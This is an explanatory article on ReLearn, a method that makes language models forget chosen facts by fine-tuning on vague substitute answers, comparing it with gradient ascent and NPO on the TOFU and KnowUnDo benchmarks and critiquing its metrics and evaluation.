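# ReLearn: making language models forget by training on substitute answers

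## Why do some unlearning methods leave a model producing gibberish?

Most unlearning methods before ReLearn made a large language model forget chosen facts by making the original answers less likely. After this training, a model will often answer a question about those facts with one word repeated over and over, and the damage can spread to questions it should still answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed ReLearn largely because of this problem. Their method trains the model to give vague, harmless answers to questions about the facts it should forget.

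### The unlearning problem

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks from the likely ones. Training on huge collections of text can leave personal details and whole passages stored in the model's weights, where an attacker can sometimes extract them. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note that this brings developers into conflict with copyright owners and with data-protection rules such as the "right to be forgotten". In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) raise the more ordinary case of users who withdraw consent for the use of their data.

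The sure way to make a model forget unwanted data is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, call this the gold standard but say it usually takes too much computation for large models and frequent deletion requests. Developers can reduce the computation by splitting the data into shards and retraining only the part of the model affected by a request. But they have to set this up before training, and Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge it impractical for a model already in use.

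Machine unlearning aims to make a model forget part of its training data with less computation than retraining from scratch. The vanilla model has learned from a dataset $D$, which consists of the forget set $D_f$, the part the model should lose, and the retain set $D_r$, everything else. Training from scratch on $D_r$ alone would give the retrained model. An ideal unlearning method would make the vanilla model behave identically to the retrained model, but in practice researchers settle for an approximation.

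Gibberish counts as a failure if an unlearned model should behave like one retrained without the forgotten data. A model that had never seen an author's email address would still write English when someone asked for it. Xu and colleagues take this view, and ask that an answer after unlearning be relevant and fluent as well as free of the forgotten fact. Yao and colleagues did not hold their method to this standard, because they wanted to stop harmful outputs using only examples of bad answers, and they accepted nonsensical strings as safe.

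### Training against the original answer

The simplest method is gradient ascent (GA). Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more probable, and GA runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a question, $y$ for its original answer, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to that answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the forget set.

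Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that this worked with little or no harm to larger models. Later experiments had worse results, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound and the loss can keep falling long after the answer has become extremely unlikely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show this with a toy classifier. When the probability of the unwanted label is close to zero, the gradient is still about as large as the input, so each further step moves the weights by a similar amount even though there is nothing left to forget. They call the result catastrophic collapse.

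Stopping early is difficult. When Yao and colleagues applied GA to OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the loss on the harmful examples had risen above 60 after about 200 batches, but the model was still giving harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, it responded to the same prompts with only blank space. In another GA run of that length, the model also answered ordinary factual questions with nonsense.

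Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) puts a brake on this. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a method that trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one not, by throwing away the preferred half:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the strength of the brake. The gradient is the same as GA's except that each example carries a weight

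$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta}$$

This weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta=1$, an answer that has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability has a weight of about 0.02, so it has little further effect on training. With $\beta=0.1$ the weight is still 0.77, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO turns into GA. For a simple logistic model whose forget examples overlap little, Zhang and colleagues proved that the model's parameters move away from their starting values in proportion to the number of training steps under GA, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

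Both methods act on the forget set alone, so researchers usually add a term to protect the rest. Xu and colleagues test two. The first is ordinary cross-entropy training on the retain set, which they label GDR:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GDR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second, KLR, holds the model close to the vanilla model, whose weights are $\theta_0$:

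$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KLR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are identical. The dot means that the comparison covers all possible outputs, whereas cross-entropy uses only the probability of the correct answer. With the distributions in this order, the term mostly penalizes the model for giving high probability to text that the vanilla model gives low probability.

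Neither term applies to the forget questions, so neither teaches the model what to write in place of the answers it is losing. Zhao and colleagues also identify a mismatch between the combined objective and the goal of unlearning, which is to imitate a model retrained without the forget set. They write the objective as the retain loss minus $\rho$ times the forget loss. Setting $\rho$ to zero gives exactly the retrained model, since retraining just leaves out the forget set. With any positive $\rho$, the objective also pushes the model away from the old answers, so training targets a different model.

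The baselines in *ReLearn* also include SURE, an add-on from *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). SURE updates only the parts of the network with the largest forget-set gradients, to make the lost knowledge less likely to return when someone stores the weights at lower precision.

### Two sets of invented authors

Testing any of this requires facts whose origin is known. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used the language model GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 pairs in all. No model could have seen these authors in its earlier training, so fine-tuning on the pairs is the only source of the knowledge, and making a true retrained model for comparison takes little compute. The benchmark offers forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. ReLearn's tests use the 10% set, which covers 20 authors.

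In TOFU, a model must forget everything about certain people. In KnowUnDo, introduced in *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024), it must forget some facts about a person and keep others. The privacy subset describes 60 fictitious authors. The 510 questions to forget cover private details (parents, email addresses and home addresses), and the 549 to keep cover public ones (names, genres, birth details and awards). This distinction is finer than TOFU's because the same names appear in both sets.

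Xu and colleagues score the methods on TOFU's training questions, but on a held-out validation set for KnowUnDo. The vanilla model had learned the answers to those validation questions as well, so they test whether forgetting carries over to known facts that the unlearning step did not use. (ReLearn itself trains only on reworded versions of the forget questions, even for TOFU.)

### The probability seesaw

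One KnowUnDo question asks how fans can reach an author named Priya Gupta. Before unlearning, the Llama-2 model replies with an email address and a street address. After unlearning with GA or NPO, it repeats "at at at at" until it reaches the output limit. Xu and colleagues attribute such outputs to what they call the probability seesaw.

The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so when training lowers the probability of one token, others must rise. Suppose the first token of the secret answer has a probability of 0.6, the second most likely token has 0.3, and all the others together have 0.1. If training drives the first to zero and leaves the others in proportion, the second rises to 0.3/(1 − 0.6), or 0.75. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) derives this formula, assuming that the update treats all the other tokens alike. The new most likely token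 may be no safer than the old one, since it can begin a paraphrase of the same fact or a different private detail. Xu and colleagues' plots of the five most likely tokens for Llama-2 show the vanilla model's second most likely token becoming the most likely after NPO.

If training continues, it lowers the probability of the new top token too. The probability then scatters over tokens unrelated to the question, as the Llama-2 plot shows after GA. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, skips the intermediate stage. Its vanilla distribution has one tall peak, with no other token close to it, and when GA or NPO flattens that peak, the probability spreads more or less evenly over random tokens.

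*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) provides good support for the first half of this account. It sampled many alternative answers from a model and sorted them by probability. The most probable alternatives were close in meaning to the original, and both GA and NPO at first made them even more probable. The probability stayed on these paraphrases under NPO but later collapsed under GA.

The second half is less convincing. A model that spread probability over random tokens should write a mix of different words, but these outputs repeat one word, as in "at at at". Xu and colleagues report a perplexity of about 1.2 for them. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model, and 1.2 corresponds to a typical probability of around 0.8 for each token, so the model is close to certain of the next "at". Spreading probability might explain the first wrong word, but it hardly explains why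 the repetition continues. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) offers a mechanism that fits the repetition better. In its simplified model of a network, a step of gradient ascent on an already unlikely token lowers the probability of nearly all the others and shifts it to whichever token is currently the most likely.

The seesaw is therefore best taken as a description of some illustrative cases, not as a proven result or a pattern measured over the whole test set. The models labelled "GA" and "NPO" in the plots were also trained with the retain-set cross-entropy term and SURE, so the plots do not isolate the effect of either objective.

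Repetition is common in unlearned models. Maini and colleagues show an answer that degenerates into "running running running", from a model trained with GA and a KL term. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that GA typically fails by repeating tokens and NPO by repeating sentences. The repetition also affects answers outside the forget set. When the GA model in *ReLearn* is asked about another author's awards, information it should have retained, it fills half the sentence with "at".

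The result depends on how aggressively one trains the model as well as on the choice of loss. Zhang and colleagues found that NPO with a retain term gave fluent but wrong answers on TOFU, while Xu and colleagues got strings of line breaks from the same Llama-2 model. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for ten passes over the data, and Xu and colleagues used 0.0003 for five. The comparison is not exact, because Xu and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices (a technique called LoRA), which usually call for higher rates.

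### Earlier methods with replacement answers

Some unlearning methods may leave a model producing gibberish because they don't train it on what to write instead. Several groups had tried supplying a substitute before ReLearn. According to Lizzo and Heck, *Who's Harry Potter* (Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, 2023) replaced expressions particular to the books with generic ones and fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels. Yao and colleagues objected that such a model gives false answers, such as that Harry Potter is an actor or a director, and thought it would be better for the model to say nothing.

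Maini and colleagues included a baseline in TOFU that trains the model to answer the forget questions with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know". This baseline produced no gibberish in the tests in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, though Zhang and colleagues found that such models also gave these answers to common-sense questions. MEOW, by Tianle Gu and colleagues (2024), fine-tunes on "inverted facts", which contradict the originals. AltPO, by Anmol Mekala and colleagues (2025), rewards plausible alternative answers and penalises the original ones, whereas ReLearn does not use the penalty.

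## How does ReLearn train a model to forget?

ReLearn uses a second language model to rewrite each question in the forget set in several ways and write a vague answer to each version. It then uses ordinary fine-tuning to train the target model to give those answers. Unlike GA and NPO, it doesn't directly train the model to make the original answer less likely.

### From one email address to eight examples

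Isabella Marquez is one of the fictitious authors in KnowUnDo, and her email address, isabella.marquez@futuramail.es, is one of the facts to forget. Tian and colleagues also include a question about the themes of her books among those the model should still answer. ReLearn has to change the model's answers about her email without changing its answers about her writing.

Xu and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to write the new data. Starting from "What is Isabella Marquez's email address?", it produces four variants:

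| Variant | Purpose | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Avoid tying the new answer to one wording | "Can you tell me Isabella Marquez's email address?" |
| Contextual | Extend the forgetting to specific situations | "What is Isabella Marquez's email address for her professional account at XYZ Corporation?" |
| Noisy | Cope with typing errors | "WhaT iz Isabella Marquez's email addres?" |
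| Logical | Approach the fact from another direction | "What contact information does Isabella Marquez have that includes her email address?" |

The logical variant is the weakest of these. DeepSeek-V3 is prompted to reverse the relationship in the question, for example by changing the effect of X on Y to the effect of Y on X. A question about an email address has no cause and effect to reverse, and DeepSeek-V3 just produced a broader question. A true reversal would give the address and ask whose it is, but DeepSeek-V3 could not have written that because the prompt for this step contains the original question without its answer.

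Next, DeepSeek-V3 receives each variant along with the original answer and is prompted to write a professional-sounding reply that stays on topic but avoids specifics such as names, dates, places and email addresses. This substitute answer must leave out the original secret, be relevant to the question and introduce no new sensitive information. For the simple variant, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that people can reach Marquez through "an electronic messaging system". For the contextual one, it suggested the official channels of XYZ Corporation, an employer it had made up while adding context to the question. The three requirements allow harmless inventions like this.

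A language model then checks each substitute answer. It reasons step by step about whether the text would leak private information, then answers yes or no. If it answers yes, the pair goes back to the previous step for a new substitute. Xu and colleagues put the proportion of data in this step at 1% to 5%, which could mean the share they checked or the share that failed.

ReLearn also turns the substitute answers into sentence-completion pairs. In one pair, the prompt is "Isabella Marquez can be reached through" and the text to learn is "conventional electronic communication channels". Without such pairs, the model might learn to be vague only when someone asks a direct question. If every substitute answer yields one pair, the original question produces eight training examples. The answers in these examples range from about 5 to 50 words, while most of the original answers had 10 to 20. Xu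 and colleagues think this variety helps prevent overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too narrowly.

Finally, ReLearn mixes in an equal amount of generic data from two public collections, WikiQA and Chatbot Instruction. This is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on a narrow set of examples can lose unrelated abilities.

### The loss

ReLearn minimises the sum of three terms, all with the same weight:

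$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ReLearn}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GDF}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GDR}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KLR}}$$

The last two are the retain-set terms that Xu and colleagues also add to GA and NPO: cross-entropy on the correct answers, and KL divergence from the vanilla model. The new term is ordinary cross-entropy on the substitute answers and the generic data together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GDF}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \tilde{D}_f\cup D_g}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

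Here $\tilde{D}_f$ is the set of rewritten forget examples, including the completion pairs, and $D_g$ is the generic data.

The original answer appears nowhere in this formula, but training still makes it less likely. A language model derives the probability $p_k$ of each possible next token $k$ from a score $z_k$. When the training text has token $t$ in a given position, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each score is

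$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=t]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k=t]$ is 1 for the token in the training text and 0 for all others. A training step therefore raises the score of the new token and lowers every other score in proportion to its current probability.

In the Marquez example, the original answer and the first substitute both begin "Isabella Marquez can be", but the original continues with "contacted" and the substitute with "reached". Suppose the vanilla model gives "contacted" a probability of 0.9 and "reached" 0.02. The gradient is then 0.9 for "contacted", which strongly lowers its probability, and −0.98 for "reached", which raises it. Once "reached" has a probability of 0.95, "contacted" can have at most 0.05, so its gradient is close to zero. GA has no such stopping point, and it doesn't determine which tokens gain the lost probability, whereas ReLearn's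 substitute answer does.

In this example, the training makes the model less likely to begin the old answer, but no training example covers what should follow "Isabella Marquez can be contacted via email at".

Xu and colleagues report no runs with any of the three terms removed, so the role of each must mostly be inferred. Without the substitute answers, the model would have almost nothing to learn, because the vanilla model already fits the retain set closely and its divergence from itself is zero. It would go on giving out the email address. Without the generic data, every training example would concern a fictitious author, and the model might start giving evasive answers on unrelated subjects.

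Without either retain term, the only training examples about Marquez would have vague answers, and the model would probably become vague about her books too. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, similarly found that models trained to answer forget questions with stock refusals such as "I don't know" claimed ignorance too often on retain questions. Adding either of the usual retain terms did not fully prevent this. ReLearn's substitute answers differ from question to question, which may make them less likely than a stock phrase to spread to retain questions.

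The effect of removing only one of the retain terms is harder to predict, because they overlap. The vanilla model has almost memorised the retain answers, so training it to repeat them is nearly the same as training it to stay close to its original predictions. The KL term also gives some protection to the probabilities of other wordings.

The closest experiment, in *Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026), tests a different method that also trains on substitute answers and uses both retain terms. They removed each term in turn on TOFU and rated the answers from 1 to 5. Without the KL term, fluency on forget questions fell from 4.93 to 2.23. Without the retain-set cross-entropy, it fell only to 4.50, though the relevance of answers to retain questions dropped from 4.80 to 4.23. But their method also trains the model to prefer the substitute over the original answer, which makes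 the original less likely, and the KL term limits this effect. ReLearn doesn't train the model against the original answer, so removing the KL term would probably harm it less.

### Models, settings and cost

Xu and colleagues applied ReLearn to two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat and Google's gemma-2-2b-it, which have roughly 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights frozen and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the model uses

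$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. Xu and colleagues set $r$ to 8 and $\alpha$ to 16. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in Llama-2-7b, has about 16.8 million weights, while its $A$ and $B$ have about 66,000 between them, or 0.4% as many.

All training used a learning rate of 0.00001 and ran on a single A100 graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. Llama-2 was trained for three passes over the data for KnowUnDo and two for TOFU, and Gemma was trained for four passes for KnowUnDo.

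For KnowUnDo, generating the data and training the model took about 240 minutes. DeepSeek-V3 processed about 1.15 million tokens and generated about 310,000. The augmentation cost around $0.42 for each benchmark. TOFU's forget set has 400 question-and-answer pairs, so each pair cost about a tenth of a cent, and a million would cost roughly $1,000. The price of the text is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to scaling, though Xu and colleagues list the overhead of data synthesis as a limit. Training also grows, because each forget pair can become eight examples, with eight generic ones added, whereas GA would use the original pair.

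### Changing the mix and repairing a damaged model

Xu and colleagues chose the proportion of generic data by trying three ratios with Llama-2 on KnowUnDo. They measured ROUGE-L, the share of the reference answer's words that the model reproduces in the same order. This share should be low for forget questions and high for retain questions. They also tested general ability with MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems.

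| Measure | Half as much generic data as forget data (1:0.5) | Equal amounts (1:1) | Slightly more generic data (1:1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L on forget questions | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-L on retain questions | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| MMLU score | 0.4477 | 0.4491 | 0.4469 |
| GSM8K score | 0.1857 | 0.1964 | 0.1895 |

ReLearn uses a 1:1 ratio, which did best on every measure, but mostly by tiny margins. The gap between the best and worst GSM8K scores is about 14 questions out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. The only sizeable difference is in retention, which is worse with half as much generic data. This is some evidence for including generic data, though a run with none would have been a better test.

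Xu and colleagues also applied ReLearn to a Llama-2 model that NPO had already damaged, again using KnowUnDo and the same settings. The model forgot roughly as much as before, while its text quality and retention both improved a lot. It still answered a smaller share of retain questions acceptably than a model trained with ReLearn from the start. In the main results, that share is 0.26 for the NPO model and 0.74 for ReLearn, so the repaired model falls between the two.

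Xu and colleagues take this to mean that NPO had damaged the model's stored knowledge, and they suggest that more training might restore the rest. The choice of reference model for the KL term could matter too. Using the undamaged vanilla model would push the damaged model back towards its old answers, whereas using a copy of the damaged model would keep it close to its damaged state.

### What the prompts leave exposed

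ReLearn sends the information to be forgotten to the model that writes the substitute answers. This does no harm when the people are fictitious. But if a real person asked a company to delete their home address, and the company used a model hosted by another firm, it would be sharing the address with that firm. The company could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, or by replacing the address with a placeholder, since the model hardly needs the real address to write a vague answer to a question about it.

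Seeing the original answer can also affect what the writer produces. The substitute for the simple variant mentions an address format "associated with her name". This is true of Marquez's address, and it gives away the part before the @ sign to anyone willing to guess. (Many addresses follow this pattern, so DeepSeek-V3 might have written the same thing without seeing hers.)

TOFU provides a clearer example. Asked how the author Elvin Mammadov has contributed to fiction, the vanilla model replies that he "has considerably enriched the world of fiction literature" and gives details. After ReLearn, the model replies that "the individual in question" has "significantly enriched the realm of fiction literature". This reply drops the details but keeps the general claim, as expected when the prompt calls for a rephrased version of the original answer. Cong and colleagues criticise it as generic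 filler. The awkward "individual in question" probably comes from the prompt's instruction to avoid names, even though the question itself contains the name.

The checker's prompt defines private information too narrowly for TOFU. It classes parents' names, email addresses and home addresses as private, and names, occupations, birth dates and awards as public. This fits KnowUnDo, which divides its facts in almost the same way. But TOFU requires the model to forget everything about the chosen authors. Maini and colleagues built those profiles from details such as birthplace, birth year, genre, awards, book titles and parents' professions, with no email or home addresses. A substitute answer that revealed an author's award would therefore pass the check even though it broke ReLearn's first requirement. For most TOFU facts, preventing such leaks depends entirely on the writer following its instructions.

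It is hard to tell how often such facts slipped through. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Knowledge Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a copy of the project's README file from May 2025, the team released its rewritten data for KnowUnDo but only the 1% forget set for TOFU, while the published TOFU tests use the 10% set.

The checker also receives only the substitute answer, so it cannot compare that answer with the original or check whether it fits the question. Adding the original answer and the question to the prompt would let the checker catch a leaked award or book title. It would also send the secret to a language model a second time, which is another reason to run these steps locally.

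## What do ReLearn's scores measure, and how well does it do on them?

Xu and colleagues score an unlearned model on how much it forgets, how much other knowledge it keeps and how well it writes. By these scores, ReLearn forgets a little less than GA and NPO but keeps more, and its answers stay readable. However, a model that outputs gibberish gets a perfect forgetting score, and better tuning might have improved the baselines.

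### Counting forgotten and retained facts

Most earlier work measured forgetting with ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap and treats all words alike. A reply consisting only of Priya Gupta's email address would match just one word of a long reference answer, so its low score would look like successful forgetting. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested ROUGE on 60 models, half of which had learned the facts to be forgotten in TOFU. ROUGE gave a higher score to a model that had learned the facts than to one that hadn't about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

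Xu and colleagues compare key entities instead. DeepSeek-V3 lists the names, places, dates, email addresses and core nouns in the reference answer $r_i$ and in the model's answer $g_i$, leaving out any that appear in the question. A second model turns the entities into vectors, so that slightly different forms of the same entity can match. Entity coverage is the share of the reference's entities that the model's answer contains:

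$$E_i=\frac{|\mathrm{Ent}(r_i)\cap\mathrm{Ent}(g_i)|}{|\mathrm{Ent}(r_i)|}$$

A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text supports or contradicts another, then compares the two answers. For $n$ questions, the Knowledge Forgetting Rate (KFR) and Knowledge Retention Rate (KRR) are

$$\mathrm{KFR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[E_i<0.3\ \text{ or }\ \mathrm{NLI}(g_i,r_i)=\text{contradiction}\big]$$

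$$\mathrm{KRR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[E_i>0.3\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{NLI}(r_i,g_i)\neq\text{contradiction}\big]$$

An answer counts as forgotten if it contains less than 30% of the key entities or contradicts the reference. It counts as retained if it contains more than 30% and doesn't contradict the reference.

The string "at at at" has no entities, so its coverage is zero and it counts as forgotten. This is how GA gets a KFR of 1.00, and a model that returned nothing would score the same. A high KFR means little unless the model also writes sensible answers.

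The 0.3 threshold lets some leaks through. If the reference has four entities and the model reveals one, coverage is 0.25 and the answer counts as forgotten, even if the entity is a home address. Ordinary nouns make this more likely because they increase the number of entities in the reference. DeepSeek-V3 extracted eight entities from the vanilla model's answer about Elvin Mammadov: "LGBTQ", "Azerbaijani", "norms", "experiences", "narratives", "culture", "history" and "emotions". A reply that revealed only the first two, the most specific facts in the answer, would also have a coverage of 0.25. The contradiction test can hide leaks too, since a reply with the right email address and the wrong street might count as a contradiction, and so as forgotten.

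KRR is lenient in a similar way. In the ReLearn model's answer about Marco Rossi's award nominations, both awards are correct, but the reason for one nomination changes from his portrayal of Italian settings to his "historical and psychological horror". If the vanilla answer is the reference, coverage is two out of four, so the reply counts as retained unless the NLI model classifies the new reason as a contradiction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are not very sensitive to fine distinctions in knowledge.

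### A score for text quality

The Linguistic Score (LS) is supposed to catch the gibberish that KFR lets through. It combines perplexity with two measures of vocabulary that researchers have used to study the language of people with Alzheimer's disease. For a text with $N$ words, of which $V$ are different and $V_1$ appear only once, Brunet's Index and Honoré's Statistic are

$$\mathrm{BI}=N^{V^{-0.165}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{HS}=\frac{100\log N}{1-V_1/V}$$

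A varied vocabulary gives a low BI and a high HS. Xu and colleagues average each measure over the answers, then take a harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{LS}=\mathrm{HM}\big(\sigma(-\log\mathrm{PPL}),\ \sigma(-\log\mathrm{BI}),\ \sigma(\log\mathrm{HS})\big)$$

This looks more complicated than it is. Since $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, the three terms are $1/(1+\mathrm{PPL})$, $1/(1+\mathrm{BI})$ and $1/(1+1/\mathrm{HS})$. The harmonic mean of three numbers is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so

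$$\mathrm{LS}=\frac{3}{3+\mathrm{PPL}+\mathrm{BI}+1/\mathrm{HS}}$$

HS is usually in the hundreds or thousands, so $1/\mathrm{HS}$ is tiny and Honoré's Statistic barely affects the result. Neither PPL nor BI can be below 1, so LS cannot exceed 3/5, or 0.6. Good text scores far lower than that, as the answers to the question about contacting Priya Gupta show:

| Answer | PPL | BI | HS | LS from the formula |
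|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla model: her email and street address | 7.43 | 8.34 | 1,331 | 0.16 |
| ReLearn: "established communication channels" | 46.74 | 6.64 | 2,215 | 0.05 |
| GA: "at" repeated 128 times | 1.22 | 128 | 441 | 0.02 |

The GA answer would rank best of the three on perplexity alone. BI corrects this, because a text made of one repeated word has a BI equal to its length. ReLearn's answer is grammatical and has the most varied vocabulary, but its LS is still closer to that of the GA gibberish than to that of the vanilla answer. Its vague phrasing is harder for the model to predict, which raises its perplexity.

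LS clearly fails in one comparison on Gemma. After GA with the KL term, the model's answers to forget questions had a fluency rating of 1.04 out of 5 and an LS of 0.13, while ReLearn's answers had a fluency rating of 4.87 but an LS of only 0.08. The formula implies that the GA answers had a BI of about 8, which is normal for a sentence. A model that repeated one word eight times and then stopped would have the same BI, so short gibberish may have escaped the penalty.

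LS can also be far too low. After NPO with the KL term, Gemma still answered retain questions fluently, with a rating of 4.88, but its LS was 0.00 because the average perplexity was above $10^{13}$. A few extreme answers can cause this, since a single one with a perplexity of $10^{15}$ would raise the average of a hundred answers to $10^{13}$. LS does separate ReLearn from the worst baselines on Llama-2, but the fluency ratings are a better guide.

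### Results

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produced those ratings by scoring each answer to a forget question from 1 to 5 for fluency and relevance. The table compares ReLearn with NPO plus cross-entropy training on the retain set, the version that Xu and colleagues call the best baseline.

| Test | Method | KFR | KRR | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, KnowUnDo | Vanilla | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.90 | 4.74 |
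| | NPO | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| | ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 4.94 | 4.10 |
| Llama-2, TOFU | Vanilla | 0.03 | 0.94 | 4.88 | 4.32 |
| | NPO | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| | ReLearn | 0.81 | 0.98 | 4.76 | 3.55 |
| Gemma, KnowUnDo | Vanilla | 0.03 | 0.98 | 4.95 | 4.75 |
| | NPO | 0.94 | 0.59 | 1.85 | 1.74 |
| | ReLearn | 0.86 | 0.66 | 4.87 | 4.14 |

ReLearn retains more knowledge than NPO in all three tests, with a large lead for Llama-2 but a lead of only 0.07 for Gemma. It also writes much better answers to the forget questions, but it removes less of the information it is meant to forget. On TOFU, 19% of its answers to forget questions (about 38 of the 200 tested) still had at least 30% of the key entities and didn't contradict the reference.

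ReLearn's retention score (KRR) on TOFU is 0.98, but this is less impressive because the score covers questions whose answers ReLearn trained on. The held-out KnowUnDo questions are a harder test. On those, KRR fell from 0.98 to 0.74 for Llama-2, so about a quarter of the answers that the model should have retained failed the test.

The instructions to GPT-4o suit ReLearn. They say that a good answer acknowledges the question's themes without necessarily being precise, although they also penalize answers too vague to be helpful. Three volunteers rated answers as well, without knowing which model had written them:

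| Rating or test | ReLearn | NPO | GA | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers: forgetting | 4.30 | 4.82 | 4.94 | 0.00 |
| Volunteers: relevance | 4.72 | 1.22 | 1.04 | 5.00 |
| Volunteers: fluency | 4.90 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 5.00 |
| MMLU score | 0.4491 | 0.4432 | 0.4423 | 0.4516 |
| GSM8K score | 0.1963 | 0.1796 | 0.1857 | 0.1903 |

The volunteers, like GPT-4o, rated ReLearn's answers as fluent and the others as not fluent. Their scale ran from 1 to 5, so the vanilla model's 0.00 for forgetting must be an error or an undocumented convention. The relevance ratings are surprisingly high, because a 5 requires a comprehensive and precise answer, which ReLearn avoids giving by design. The volunteers probably applied the criteria loosely. Xu and colleagues don't say how many answers the volunteers rated.

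On MMLU and GSM8K, the tests of general ability, ReLearn did best of the three unlearned models, but its lead over NPO on GSM8K is about 22 questions out of 1,319, which could be chance. GA and NPO lost surprisingly little. Solving a GSM8K problem normally involves writing out several steps, and models that wrote "at at at" about fictitious authors could still do this almost as well as before. The damage seems to be concentrated on questions similar to those in the unlearning data, rather than a general loss of language.

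### Was the comparison fair?

ReLearn had the advantage of generic data and several rewordings of every forget question, which the baselines lacked. Its loss also includes both retain-set terms, while each GA or NPO run had only one. On KnowUnDo, NPO with retain-set cross-entropy had a KRR of 0.45 but wrote gibberish in reply to forget questions. With the KL term instead, its KRR was only 0.35, but its fluency on forget questions was 4.65. A run with both terms might have achieved both the higher KRR and the fluency, but Xu and colleagues don't report one.

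Xu and colleagues tuned the baselines by trying four learning rates, from 0.000005 to 0.0003, and reporting the one with the best balance of KFR, KRR and LS. But a broken model gets the highest KFR score, so this method could favour aggressive training. For NPO with retain-set cross-entropy on TOFU, they chose the highest rate, 30 times ReLearn's. On KnowUnDo they also plotted results from a series of checkpoints, and the baselines still had a worse trade-off between forgetting and retention than ReLearn.

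Other researchers got much better results from NPO. Zhang and colleagues reported that it remained effective on TOFU even when the forget set was 50% to 90% of the data. Dorna and colleagues tuned eight methods on TOFU, with 27 trials each, and measured utility with a score that includes fluency on forget questions. NPO scored 0.99, compared with 1.00 for the model before unlearning and 0.79 for GA with retain-set training. NPO can therefore remove knowledge without ruining the model's writing, so its collapse in *ReLearn* was probably due largely to the settings used there.

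Dorna and colleagues also tested methods that supply a new answer. AltPO had a utility of 0.95, and training on "I don't know" had 0.93. They did not test ReLearn. Xu and colleagues cite AltPO and MEOW but did not compare ReLearn with any other replacement-answer method. Their results support training on a substitute answer over poorly tuned reverse optimization, but they can't show that ReLearn's substitutes are better than other kinds.

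Xu and colleagues also never tested ReLearn without the question variants or the check for leaks, so fine-tuning on one vague answer per question might work nearly as well.

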